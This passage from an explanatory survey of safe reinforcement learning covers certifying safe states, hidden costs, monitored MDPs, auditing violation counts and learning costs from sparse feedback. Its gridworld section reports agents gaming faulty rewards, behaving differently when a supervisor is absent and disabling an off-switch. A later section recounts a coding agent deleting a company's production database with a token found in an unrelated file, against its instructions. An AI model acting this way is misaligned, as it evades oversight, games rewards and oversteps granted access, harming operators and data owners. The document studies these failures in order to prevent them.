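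To estimate the margin in a cell, their algorithm averages the measurements taken within a radius $\lambda$. The average can be wrong because nearby cells differ, by at most $L\lambda$, and because the measurements are noisy. The algorithm subtracts the allowance for both errors to get the lower bound. In their 20-by-20 test grid, $L$ was 0.08 and $\lambda$ was 1, so it always subtracted 0.08 for the difference between cells. With the noise level and confidence they chose, it subtracts a total of about 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. If $h$ were 0.5, a cell with an average reading of 0.7 would fail after one measurement and pass after ten.

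The algorithm then applies the same margin rule and test for a route in and back. It also keeps an optimistic set of states that might still be safe. The agent travels to a certified state that borders an uncertified member of this set, choosing the one with the widest range, and updates only the cells within $\lambda$ of each measurement. When all the ranges in the certified region are narrow enough, the agent stops expanding the region and looks for reward there. As it collects more reward measurements, its policy comes close to the best one available within the region.

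Each update takes the same time however many measurements the agent has. On Martian terrain, the new algorithm's first phase took 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 for Wachi and Sui's algorithm. The new algorithm had no violations, compared with one for the older algorithm. Murali and colleagues also report that it certified 1,979 states, compared with 674, but this comparison is hard to interpret because they describe the terrain as a 40-by-40 grid, which has only 1,600 cells. The new algorithm's main disadvantage is that it needs more measurements than a Gaussian process to expand the region.

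### Where the margin rule fails

The margin rule depends entirely on $L$, and the agent can't check $L$ without visiting the places that the rule is meant to judge. This is how far the rule certifies in the earlier example, with a lower bound of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5:

| Assumed $L$ | Certified distance | Lowest possible margin there if the true $L$ is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | −0.7 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 |
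| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If the designer assumes $L$ is 0.2 and the true value is 0.4, the rule certifies a state whose margin may be only 0.1. The agent discovers the error only by entering the state. In the algorithm by Murali and colleagues, a low value of $L$ also makes the allowance $L\lambda$ too small, which raises the lower bound. If $L$ is too high, the agent is safe but may be unable to leave its starting region. With the values in the last row of the table, the rule certifies no new cell on a grid with cells one unit apart.

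Murali and colleagues suggest that designers can estimate $L$ from data. This works if the data include the steepest changes in the environment. Measurements from a flat, safe starting area will give a low estimate of $L$, but the steepest slopes may be at the edge of a crater the rover hasn't seen.

With a binary signal, the rule can't certify anything useful. Suppose the signal is 1 in safe cells and 0 in unsafe ones, and the threshold is 0.5. Since a safe cell can be next to an unsafe one, the signal can change by 1 over a distance of 1, so $L$ has to be at least 1. From a safe cell, the rule then certifies a distance of

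$$\frac{1-0.5}{1}=0.5,$$

which doesn't reach the next cell. A smaller $L$ would certify neighbours, but only by assuming that no safe cell borders an unsafe one. In a continuous space, no finite $L$ is large enough, because the signal changes from 1 to 0 across a boundary of no width.

A graded measurement has the same problem if the change from safe to unsafe is abrupt. The ice on a lake may be firm enough to give a reading of 0.9 right up to the edge of a hole. Turchetta and colleagues give a discontinuous safety feature as an example of when safe exploration is impossible without other knowledge.

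A designer can sometimes solve this by measuring the distance to the nearest hole instead, like the island robot's distance to water. $L$ is then 1 however sharp the edge is, but the robot needs a sensor that can detect the hole from where it stands.

### Practising in a simulator

A simulator lets the agent make its first mistakes where they do no harm. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues use one to train a policy only to stay safe, and then use this policy to protect a second one while it learns to reach different goals. They reason that the same physical laws usually apply everywhere, so a robot that has learned to keep its balance in one room can also do so in the next.

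During the first phase, the simulator starts the robot in many states, including ones close to failure. The robot learns to return to a comfortable region, such as the states where the pole is nearly upright and the cart is moving slowly. It also learns to predict how many steps this will take and how close it will come to failure on the way. This prediction requires a continuous measure of the distance to failure.

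In the second phase, the safety policy takes over when the predicted return time, averaged over the worst 10% of outcomes, is too long. For the cart, it took control when this average exceeded 70 steps and gave it back when the average fell below 30. Because the two limits differ, control doesn't switch back and forth at every step.

The cart had at most 27 failures in any of its 12 training runs of 500,000 steps, and a simulated drone had at most 7 in any of its 9 runs of a million steps. Some runs had none. The method had far fewer failures than an ordinary learning algorithm, but it has no formal guarantee, and its results depended heavily on the first phase. One safety policy for the cart led to no failures in any of its three runs, while another led to more than 25.

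In every failure with the cart, the safety policy was in control but had taken over too late. In a typical failure, the networks' risk predictions differed sharply beforehand, which suggests that the cart had practised too little in similar states. Setting both limits to 30 steps eliminated failures, but the cart reached very few of its goals. Even with limits of 70 and 30 steps, it reached about 70% of them, compared with 98% for the ordinary algorithm.

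Both phases took place in simulation with the same dynamics, so these experiments don't show what would happen on a real drone with a slightly bent rotor. The tests by Wendl and colleagues are more informative because the agent had to learn under different dynamics from those that produced the baseline. In either case, practice can only prepare the agent for hazards that the simulator includes.

### What each method needs and what it promises

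| Method | What the designer has to provide | What the method promises |
|---|---|---|
| Damage signal alone (Castellano and colleagues) | The ability to try any action in any state | The agent finds every unsafe action in finite expected time, by running into hazards |
| DOPE (Bura and colleagues) | A baseline policy and its expected cost, which is below the limit | With high probability, the expected cost of every episode is within the limit |
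| Reward-free exploration (Huang and colleagues) | A cost function, a baseline policy and its margin below the limit | The same during exploration, and a nearly optimal policy for any later reward |
| Policy priors (Wendl and colleagues) | A baseline policy that is cautious from every state, and limits on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost change | The same cost guarantee in continuous spaces, with an average loss of reward that shrinks over time |
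| SafeMDP (Turchetta and colleagues) | A safe starting set, the result of every move, a measurable margin, $L$, and a bound on the margin's complexity | With high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and certifies nearly all it can safely reach |
| Local averages (Murali and colleagues) | The same, without the bound on complexity, and a limit on the noise | With high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and its policy is nearly optimal within the certified region |
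| Practice in simulation (Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues) | A simulator that can start anywhere, and a continuous measure of distance to failure | No guarantee; between 0 and 27 failures per run in tests |

A guarantee that holds "with high probability" also needs to specify that probability. Murali and colleagues set the permitted chance of failure at 5% for a whole training run, however long it lasts. If a company trained 100 rovers separately under this guarantee, up to five on average could enter an unsafe state, even if every assumption were true.

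## Unsafe states that send no signal

Suppose a robot carries boxes across a warehouse through either passage X or passage Y. An old cable runs under the floor of one passage, and each crossing damages it a little. No sensor monitors the cable. Whichever passage the robot takes, it receives the same reward and a cost of zero, and the episode continues.

On the two islands that differ in a single cell, the robot had to break once to find the water, but it could then avoid that cell. In the warehouse, the robot receives no signal when it crosses the cable, so it can cross ten thousand times without learning that this is unsafe.

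### Two warehouses that produce the same data

Two warehouses are identical except that the cable is under X in one and under Y in the other. The learner starts with no data, so it chooses its first action with the same probabilities in both. The observations that follow also have the same probabilities in both, so its second action does too, as does every later one. This holds for any learning rule, including one that makes random choices, and for a neural network of any size.

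Let $p_X$ and $p_Y$ be the probabilities that the robot enters each passage during an episode. If it always finishes the task, it enters at least one of them, so

$$p_X+p_Y\ge 1\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \max(p_X,p_Y)\ge \tfrac12 .$$

The chance of a violation is $p_X$ if the cable is under X and $p_Y$ if it is under Y. A learner that always finishes therefore enters the unsafe passage with probability at least one half in one of the two warehouses.

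The limit applies to every episode, however late in training, so over 10,000 episodes the expected number of violations is at least 5,000 in one of the warehouses. A robot that chooses its route by coin toss before each trip has exactly this expected number. A robot that maximises reward can do much worse. If X is one step shorter, it learns to use X every time, and if the cable is in X, nearly every trip damages the cable. The recorded number of violations is zero in all these cases.

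The robot can reduce the risk by finishing less often. If it finishes with probability $f$, the limit falls to $f/2$, and a robot that never moves is safe. Extra passages help only if most of them are safe. With ten passages, the limit is 10% if one is unsafe and 90% if nine are.

To do better, the learner needs information that differs between the two warehouses, or an assumption about which is more likely. An electrician with a wiring plan could label the passages. A light that fails a week later would also help, if someone traced the failure back to the robot's route. A cable detector could provide a safety margin, and a baseline policy known to be safe would show the right passage by using it. If the designer knows only that nine warehouses in ten have the cable under X, a robot that always uses Y does damage on every trip in one warehouse in ten. The learner could also generalise from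 other floors, but only by assuming that passages that look alike are equally safe.

More episodes, a larger penalty or a stricter cost budget would make no difference, because the termination and cost signals are the same in both warehouses.

### Hidden harm in AI Safety Gridworlds

Leike and colleagues built several small tasks in which the agent can't observe the harm it does. The reward matches the hidden performance function, which scores what the designers actually want, in four of the nine environments and differs from it in the other five. These are the five, with Island Navigation for comparison:

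| Task | What the designers don't want | What the agent receives for it | Does this break the identifiability assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Pushing a box to a place from which the agent can't push it back | Nothing | Yes |
| Absent Supervisor | Crossing a forbidden tile | −30 if the supervisor is present, otherwise nothing | Yes, when the supervisor is away |
| Off-switch | Pressing a button that disables the off-switch | Only the usual −1 for each extra step | Yes |
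| Tomato watering | Standing in the bucket instead of watering | The highest possible reward | Yes, because the signal is false |
| Boat race | Moving back and forth over one tile instead of sailing round the track | Reward for each crossing in the right direction | Not directly, since the tile itself is harmless |
| Island Navigation | Entering the water | The end of the episode | No |

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each task. In four tasks, both earned a high reward but scored poorly on the hidden function. They left the box stuck, crossed the forbidden tile when the supervisor was away, stood in the bucket in the tomato task, and moved back and forth over one tile in the boat task. A2C also learned to disable the off-switch, while Rainbow ignored it. In Island Navigation, both learned to reach the goal,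 but only after entering the water more than 100 times.

Leike and colleagues expected these failures because neither algorithm can learn about the performance function. They also point out that when the reward is correct, training tends to fix mistakes because the agent earns more reward by avoiding them. A faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct its behavior.

The box task is the clearest example of an unsignalled unsafe state. The hidden function subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, but the agent would see exactly the same data if nobody cared about the box. Leike and colleagues suggest a general preference for reversible actions as one remedy. This would protect the box, but it assumes something about what people want, and it would be wrong for a bread-slicing robot because slicing can't be undone.

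In Absent Supervisor, the agent can see whether the supervisor is there, so it learns a different policy for each case. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections, so that the agent always has a reason to behave as if someone were watching. If the safe route takes four extra steps, each of which lowers the reward by 1, and the punishment is 30, inspecting just over 13% of crossings is enough, provided the agent can't predict which ones. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) has since tested language models on text versions of these gridworlds.

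### Recording feedback as missing

In the warehouse log, a cost of zero could mean that a crossing was harmless or that nobody measured the damage. A monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, distinguishes these two cases. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no feedback, even though the spill is just as bad.

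A Mon-MDP adds a second process, called the monitor, to the usual environment. The monitor has its own states and actions, such as "on", "off" and "ask for feedback", and determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward $r_t$. Instead of $r_t$, the agent receives

$$\hat r_t=\begin{cases} r_t & \text{if the monitor reveals the reward},\\ \bot & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The symbol $\bot$ means "not observed" and isn't a number. The agent still aims to maximise the true rewards, including those it can't see, plus any reward from the monitor, which is often a small penalty for being watched.

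Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested what happens when a learner replaces $\bot$ with 0. Their simulated robot earns a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and can ask to be monitored, which reduces its reward by 0.2 per step. The agent that used zeros asked for monitoring all the time, because watering seemed worthless without it. Another agent, which learned to predict rewards from those it had seen, soon stopped asking and kept watering. Penalties would have the opposite effect on an agent that used zeros, because watering an already wet plant would bring a penalty of 1 when monitored and appear to bring none otherwise.

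Hidden rewards also defeat optimism, a common approach to exploration in which the agent assumes that anything it hasn't tried is good. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, give the example of a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large coin further away. The agent can see what the coins are worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent never presses the button, so it keeps collecting the nearby coin, whose value it overestimates, and never sees the reward that would correct the estimate. If the coin did hidden damage, the agent would keep collecting it for the same reason.

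### When the agent can never see the feedback

If the agent can eventually observe every reward, it can learn the best policy. If some rewards stay hidden forever, several environments with different best policies may fit all the data. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call such a problem unsolvable. In the extreme case, which they call hopeless, any policy could be the best one, for instance because the agent never sees a reward.

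*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a minimax rule for unsolvable problems. The agent considers all the environments it can't tell apart, assumes that every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value, and follows the policy that is best in that case. In the paper's example, going up leads to gold bars and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never observe which. Under the minimax rule, the agent takes the gold, even if the treasure is there.

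An agent that applied this rule from the start might never look for rewards that are merely hard to see. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm therefore uses two kinds of episode. In an "optimize" episode, the agent plans using the lowest possible reward, $r_{\min}$, for any action whose reward it has never seen, and slightly optimistic estimates for the others. In an "observe" episode, the agent ignores the task and receives an artificial reward for trying actions whose true reward it has never seen. This artificial reward shrinks with each failed attempt, and observe episodes become rarer as training goes on.

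The main test is a gridworld called Bottleneck, where a treasure chest gives a reward of 1, gold bars give 0.1 and a snake gives −10. Several other cells have a reward of −10 that the agent can never see. The agent sees the remaining rewards only while a monitor is on. It can switch the monitor on or off with a button, and it loses 0.2 reward for each step the monitor is on. In a harder version, the monitor reveals a reward only 5% of the time when it is on.

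The results are averages over 30 training runs. In both versions, the agent learned to reach the chest while avoiding the snake and the hidden penalties. The best earlier algorithm, Directed-E², kept entering the cells with hidden penalties because it started with random guesses about their value and never received anything to correct them. When the new algorithm knew in advance how the 5% monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps to find the right policy. It did better than Directed-E² on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about equally well on the other five.

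Bottleneck favours a pessimistic rule because its hidden rewards are the worst possible. The agent would have avoided those cells even if they had been harmless. Part of the difference also comes from the starting guesses, as Kazemipour and colleagues note that Directed-E² would eventually learn the right policy too if its guesses were pessimistic. The new algorithm has to count visits to each state, so it can't yet handle problems with very many states.

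### From hidden rewards to hidden costs

In the safety equivalent of the minimax rule, an agent should assume the highest possible cost for any action whose cost it has never observed. In the warehouse with a budget of zero, this rules out both X and Y, so the robot stays where it is. If there were also a longer passage with a working sensor that recorded no damage, the robot would use it. Pessimism is therefore most useful when there is a measured alternative, as in Bottleneck.

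The agent can apply the rule only if it knows that the cost is missing. Kazemipour and colleagues assume a truthful monitor, which reveals either the true reward or $\bot$, and they explicitly exclude a monitor that always returns 0. But ordinary safety signals often work like the excluded monitor. For example, a robot with a bumper switch only at the front records a cost of 0 when it backs into a table.

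A designer who knows what the sensors cover can often fix this without knowing which states are unsafe. The program can record contact at the front as 0 or 1 and contact at the back as "not measured". This doesn't help with dangers that nobody has thought of, since no one would know to mark them as unmeasured.

The exploration method is harder to transfer because observe episodes send the agent towards actions with unknown results. In Bottleneck, these include moving into cells with a hidden reward of −10. The published scores come from test episodes without exploration, so they don't include the penalties from these visits. For a physical robot, each visit could be a real violation, and it wouldn't produce a label if the cost is permanently hidden.

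Generalisation can fill in some of the missing feedback. In another experiment by Mohammedalamen and Bowling, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room, but learned to water plants about equally well in both halves. They then put cacti in the right half and gave a hidden penalty of 1 for watering them. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, even though its input clearly distinguished them.

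A more cautious version used 500 reward models and repeatedly drew ten of them, optimising the policy for the one that predicted the worst result. The robot had seen ordinary plants and cacti in the monitored half, but the other half contained some new kinds of plant. The cautious policy watered one of these new kinds about 80% less often than the original policy, and watered ordinary plants slightly more often. This works when the models' predictions differ for something unfamiliar, but if all 500 had learned that cacti should be watered, using the worst prediction would have made no difference.

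### A deletion that looked like any other request

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file to send a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. There was no confirmation step, and the deletion took nine seconds.

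Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account. The request had valid credentials, so Railway's system carried it out as it would have for a person or an ordinary script. At that point, a request to delete a disposable test volume would have succeeded in the same way, and nothing in the process distinguished routine cleanup from the loss of a company's records.

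This is a real case of an unsafe action that succeeded without any warning. It happened in deployment, not in training, so it isn't evidence about how reinforcement learning algorithms respond to missing signals. If a developer later used the session as training data and rewarded successful requests, the deletion would be rewarded too.

Unlike the warehouse robot, the agent could have found out what it was about to do by checking which environment the volume belonged to. It also had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. According to Crane, the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That may be true, but a language model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted.

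Railway eventually recovered the data. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that volumes deleted through the company's API would now be recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted from the website already were. An agent still gets no signal that a deletion is harmful, but the delay gives a person time to notice and undo it.

### Auditing a violation count

Suppose a developer reports that a robot had 20 violations in 10,000 training episodes. This usually means that the safety signal flagged 20 episodes. To estimate how many it missed, someone has to inspect some of the other 9,980:

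1. Define what counts as unsafe without referring to the signal.
2. Choose unflagged episodes at random, using recordings such as video or full sensor data.
3. Have a person, or a detector that played no part in training, look for unsafe states.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the share of unflagged episodes that are unsafe, and multiply it by 9,980.
5. Check the 20 flagged episodes too, since some may be false alarms.

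Suppose the inspector checks 300 unflagged episodes and finds nothing unsafe. If a share $p$ of all unflagged episodes is unsafe, the chance of this result is about $(1-p)^{300}$. For $p=1\%$, this is

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05 .$$

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%, or about 100 missed violations, five times the number the developer reported. Even after an inspection that finds no violations, the true total could plausibly be 120.

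A shortcut known as the rule of three gives the same answer. For a clean sample of $n$ episodes, the upper bound is the value of $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Unflagged episodes inspected, none unsafe | Upper bound on the share that are unsafe | Upper bound on missed violations |
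|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | About 1,000 |
| 100 | 3% | About 300 |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | About 20 |

The last column counts each unsafe episode as one violation, so it is too low if the robot can enter several unsafe states in an episode. If the inspector finds one unsafe episode, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the bound for a sample of 300 rises to about 160 missed violations.

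The 95% means that if the developer missed 100 or more violations, a random sample of 300 would include none of them at most about 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the developer missed fewer than 100. If the developer missed 33, the sample would include none of them more than a third of the time, so finding none is weak evidence that the reported count is right.

Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm uses the same reasoning to decide how long to keep looking for a hidden reward. After $n$ failed attempts to see it, the algorithm's upper bound on the chance of seeing it is $1-e^{-\beta/n}$, where $\beta$ is a setting. With $\beta=3$ and 300 failed attempts, the bound is also about 1%.

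The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every unsafe state. If the inspector catches only 80% of unsafe episodes, the bound rises from 100 to about 125. If the inspector only rereads the training signal, the audit adds no information, because every unflagged episode has a cost of zero by definition.

Testing the sensors before training isn't enough either, because training can change which accidents happen. Training with a budget of zero moved the delivery robot from route A, where its sensors recorded every accident, to route B, where they recorded none. Since the true accident rate on B was 20%, inspecting 14 random episodes from the trained robot would have revealed the problem with more than 95% probability.

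An audit of the final policy needs a separate sample of episodes from that policy, because an average over the whole training run could hide a late change. If the developer then adds the inspector's labels to the training signal, the next audit needs a different check, because the robot may learn to avoid only the dangers the inspector can see. Leike and colleagues make a similar point about their gridworld tests, which can reveal a safety problem but can't prove that there isn't one.

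## Recovering unsafe states from late, pooled or noisy signals

Safety signals often don't identify the unsafe state. A passenger may stop a self-driving car without explaining which manoeuvre prompted the stop, or a reviewer may reject an hour of video with a single click. The learner then has to infer where the problem occurred.

### Which state was to blame

Suppose an episode passes through states A, B and C, and a reviewer flags it as unsafe. Another episode passes through only A and B, and the reviewer doesn't flag it. If the labels are correct and the danger lies in individual states, the flag alone shows only that at least one of the three states is unsafe. The unflagged episode shows that A and B are safe, so C is unsafe.

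Now suppose that every episode that visits B also visits C. The flags would be the same whether B is unsafe, C is unsafe or both are, so, as with the two warehouses, more episodes don't help. The agent can stay safe by avoiding both states, but it loses a lot of reward if B is on the way to the goal. If the learner labels only B unsafe, a later policy may reach C without passing through B. To find out which states are unsafe, the agent has to visit one without the other, which may be impossible or may cause the harm it is meant to avoid.

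Statisticians call this multiple-instance learning. As *SafeMIL* (2025) defines it, the learner receives bags of items, and a bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive. *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey, warns that the learner is more likely to mark a harmless item as positive if that item often appears alongside a positive one. Current work on AI agents uses labels of this kind. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which trains computer-use agents, checks for forbidden events after every action but labels the whole trajectory unsafe if any step triggers one.

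Long episodes make the problem harder. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, 37% of 100-step episodes contain no unsafe steps, but only 0.7% of 500-step episodes do. When the reviewer flags nearly every episode, few states can be cleared as safe.

### An observer who may stop the agent

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, study an observer who puts up with some bad behaviour before stepping in. Every action in every state has a cost $c$ that the agent never sees. The observer adds up these costs, and at step $h$ stops the episode with probability

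$$\rho\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{h}c_t(s_t,a_t)-b\Big),\qquad \rho(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

The number $b$ measures the observer's patience. If $b$ is 4, an agent with no costs so far has a 1.8% chance of being stopped at each step. The chance rises to 50% when the costs total 4, and to 88% when they total 6. The episode may end in a harmless state because of costs from much earlier steps. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this model a termination Markov decision process, or TerMDP.

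The learner estimates the costs by maximum likelihood, choosing the costs that make the observed record most probable. Each step at which the observer stops the agent adds $\log\rho_h$ to the total, and each step at which the observer could have stopped it but didn't adds $\log(1-\rho_h)$. The learner maximises this total minus a small penalty that discourages extreme estimates.

Episodes that nobody stops are therefore informative too. Suppose a car drives over a coin on the road, and the passenger lets it continue for another 30 steps. With $b=4$, the chance of this is 58% if driving over the coin has zero cost, but only 2% if the cost is 2, so a single uninterrupted drive is good evidence that the passenger doesn't mind coins.

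We can also use the observer's silence to separate B from C when one always follows the other, which we can't do with a single label at the end of the episode. If B comes a step before C, the observer can stop the agent in between. If $b$ is known, we can infer the cost of B from how often the observer stops the agent right after B, and the cost of C from how that frequency changes after C.

The main guarantee is that the estimate improves separately for each state and action. With high probability, and ignoring logarithms, the error after $n$ visits is at most proportional to

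$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,|S||A|\,H L^3}{n}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode and $L$ limits the overall size of the costs. Four times as many visits halve the bound.

The factor $\kappa$ is large when the observer is nearly certain to stop or nearly certain not to, because a small extra cost then hardly changes the probability of a stop. If an episode can begin without any cost, $\kappa$ is at least 57 for $b=4$ and about 3,000 for $b=8$. The number of visits needed for a given bound is proportional to $\kappa$, so learning from a very patient observer can take many visits.

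The algorithm with this guarantee assumes the lowest costs that fit the data, so the agent tries unfamiliar actions as if the observer won't object. The total reward it loses while learning grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The guarantee covers only this lost reward, and the algorithm sets no limit on the hidden costs. The agent avoids them only because it earns nothing after being stopped.

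A practical version trains three neural networks to estimate the costs, takes the lowest estimate, and gives the policy a running total of these estimates. It also discounts future reward by the estimated chance that the episode will continue. Tennenholtz and colleagues tested it in Backseat Driver, a game in which the agent drives on a five-lane road and earns reward by overtaking. The simulated passenger disliked coins, which the agent could see but had no other reason to avoid. The agent earned an average reward of 8.7, compared with 5.9 for a standard algorithm with a fixed penalty for being stopped.

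They then asked five people to watch recorded drives and stop them in cases of "continual discomfort", and used the resulting 512 stops to train a simulated passenger. With this passenger, the method earned 8.3 and the fixed penalty earned 7.4, a smaller difference than the spread between runs. A variant that also subtracted the estimated costs from the reward earned 11.8. All these scores measure driving reward, so they are only indirect evidence of how often the car did something the passenger disliked.

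### Turning episode labels into state costs

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) assumes that the designer knows the cost budget but can't write the cost function. An evaluator watches an episode, divides it into segments, and labels a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. A segment can be as long as the whole episode.

If $p(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that an action in a state is safe, the probability that the whole segment is safe is the product

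$$\prod_{t} p(s_t,a_t).$$

An untrained network might start with estimates near 0.5, and 0.5 multiplied by itself 500 times is practically zero. Training on the product is then unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead copy each segment's label onto every state in it and train an ordinary classifier. With enough data, its estimate approaches

$$p(s,a)=\frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a)+d_b(s,a)},$$

where $d_g$ and $d_b$ measure how often the pair appears in safe and unsafe segments. The program assigns a cost of 1 if this estimate is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

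Suppose the evaluator has flagged ten episodes of A, B, C and cleared six episodes of A, B. The estimate for C is 0, so C gets a cost. A and B each get $6/16$, or about 0.38, so they also get a cost, even though the six clean episodes prove them safe. With 20 clean episodes in total, their estimates would rise to $20/30$ and the costs would disappear. The product would have given the right answer from the start, but training with it is less stable.

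If the labels are correct and there is data on every state, the inferred cost is never lower than the true cost, because an unsafe state never appears in a safe segment and so its estimate is always 0. A policy that is within budget on the inferred cost is therefore also within budget on the true cost. The proof assumes that the evaluator never misses a danger, but the rule itself tolerates some misses. If the evaluator overlooked C in 20% of the episodes that include C, the estimate would be 0.2 and C would still get a cost, but C would count as safe if the evaluator overlooked it more than half the time.

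Overestimated costs can also persist because they keep the agent away from the safe states where it could correct them, as early drownings did on the island. Chirra and colleagues suspect this is partly why policies became too cautious when only recent feedback was kept.

To save the evaluator's time, the program sends them only novel episodes. It converts each state into a short binary code, so that similar states usually share a code, and counts how often each code has appeared in earlier feedback. An episode is novel if enough of its states have codes with a count of zero. The program sends fewer episodes as the agent runs out of new states to visit. In the main comparison, this worked better than choosing episodes at random or choosing those with the most uncertain predictions. However, the evaluator never sees an episode with nothing new in it, even if earlier labels left it unclear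 whether its states were safe.

These are some of the results on Safety-Gymnasium and similar tasks. "Known" is the best run of a Lagrangian method that uses the true cost, and "inferred" is the average of six runs with the learned cost, so the comparison favours the known cost.

| Task | What one label covers | Episodes shown | Reward: known, inferred | Safety: known, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
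| Point robot, circle | 500 steps | 890 | 45.3, 36.4 | 0.4%, 1.9% of steps in violation |
| Car, circle | 500 steps | 1,063 | 14.3, 9.4 | 0.8%, 0.5% of steps in violation |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 1,000 steps | 4,113 | 2,787, 2,113 | 0.4%, 0.1% of steps in violation |
| Walker, speed limit | 1,000 steps | 4,170 | 2,947, 2,783 | 0.2%, 0.1% of steps in violation |
| Point robot, goal | 1 step | 7,892 | 26.2, 24.7 | Cost of 34.2, 35.1 (limit 40) |
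| Point robot, push | 1 step | 6,409 | 6.0, 2.7 | Cost of 26.1, 30.5 (limit 35) |

Whole-episode labels worked well when the danger was a simple limit on position or speed. In the goal and push tasks, the robot touches small obstacles so briefly that Chirra and colleagues needed a label for every step. The goal task required about 7.9 million labels, which only a program with access to the true cost could supply. They also labelled single steps in a driving simulator, where an untrained car drove so dangerously that every long segment would have been unsafe.

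A cost learned with one robot can also be useful for another. On the circle task, a four-legged robot trained with the point robot's learned cost had fewer violations than one trained with the true cost, but it earned a lower reward (2.0 compared with 2.7).

### When the budget is hidden too

A person who rejects an episode may have no cost or budget in mind. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) assumes only that the labeller can judge whether an episode has been acceptable so far, and that an episode can't become acceptable again after a violation. If an episode is acceptable at step 20 but not at step 40, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40.

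Their network gives every step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors so far is the predicted probability that the episode is still acceptable. The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor. If the prediction drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the factor is one third and the cost is about 1.1. A step that leaves the prediction unchanged has zero cost, even in an episode that ends badly. A standard Lagrangian method can then train on these costs.

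They tested this on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25. With 1,000 episodes labelled every 5 or 20 steps, the average cost was below the limit in all 12 tasks. Fewer labels per episode made some tasks much harder. With a single label at the end of each of 5,000 episodes, the half-cheetah's average cost was 50.8, but the ant's was still below the limit at 16.6.

Low and colleagues also flipped labels at random in both directions, so that some violations looked acceptable. With 20% of labels wrong, cost went over the limit in three of the four tasks they tried, and the hopper's cost rose from 18 to 49. The hopper was already over the limit, at 33.9, with 5% of labels wrong, although they describe the method as robust to moderate noise.

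In a small test with real human labels, a person marked whether the half-cheetah fell within 150 steps. After 100 labels per run, it stayed up in 67% of test episodes with Low and colleagues' method, compared with 50% for Chirra and colleagues' method. Each method had only three runs, and the results varied a lot. Low and colleagues say their costs are substitutes that are useful for control, and don't claim to have recovered the labeller's hidden costs.

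### Moving a late signal back to its cause

A signal can also come late, as when the island robot's motor shorts out after the robot is back on dry land. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse et al., 2026) addresses this kind of delay in a fixed set of recorded episodes, where the only safety signal is the point at which a supervisor stopped the recording.

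A network reads each episode step by step and predicts whether the supervisor will stop it. The cost of a step is the change in this prediction, and the last step's cost also includes any remaining error. Suppose the predictions over four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the supervisor does stop the episode. The costs are then 0.1, 0, 0.7 and 0.2, which add up to the original label of 1. On the island, the prediction should jump when the robot touches the water, so that step would get most of the cost.

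Each episode's total cost stays the same, so every policy's expected total cost does too, and the best policy doesn't change. This is true no matter how inaccurate the network is, as long as later costs aren't discounted. A more accurate network helps the cost critic learn which steps to avoid.

Gelo and colleagues tested the method on simulated highway driving and a robot arm, with 5,000 recorded episodes of each, and report that it cut violations roughly fivefold. When they moved the stop labels in the driving task by up to 15 steps or flipped 20% of the safety labels, violations increased less than with the comparison methods.

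The network learns statistical associations rather than causes, so if the reckless drivers in a dataset also prefer the left lane, it may attribute part of the cost to the left lane.

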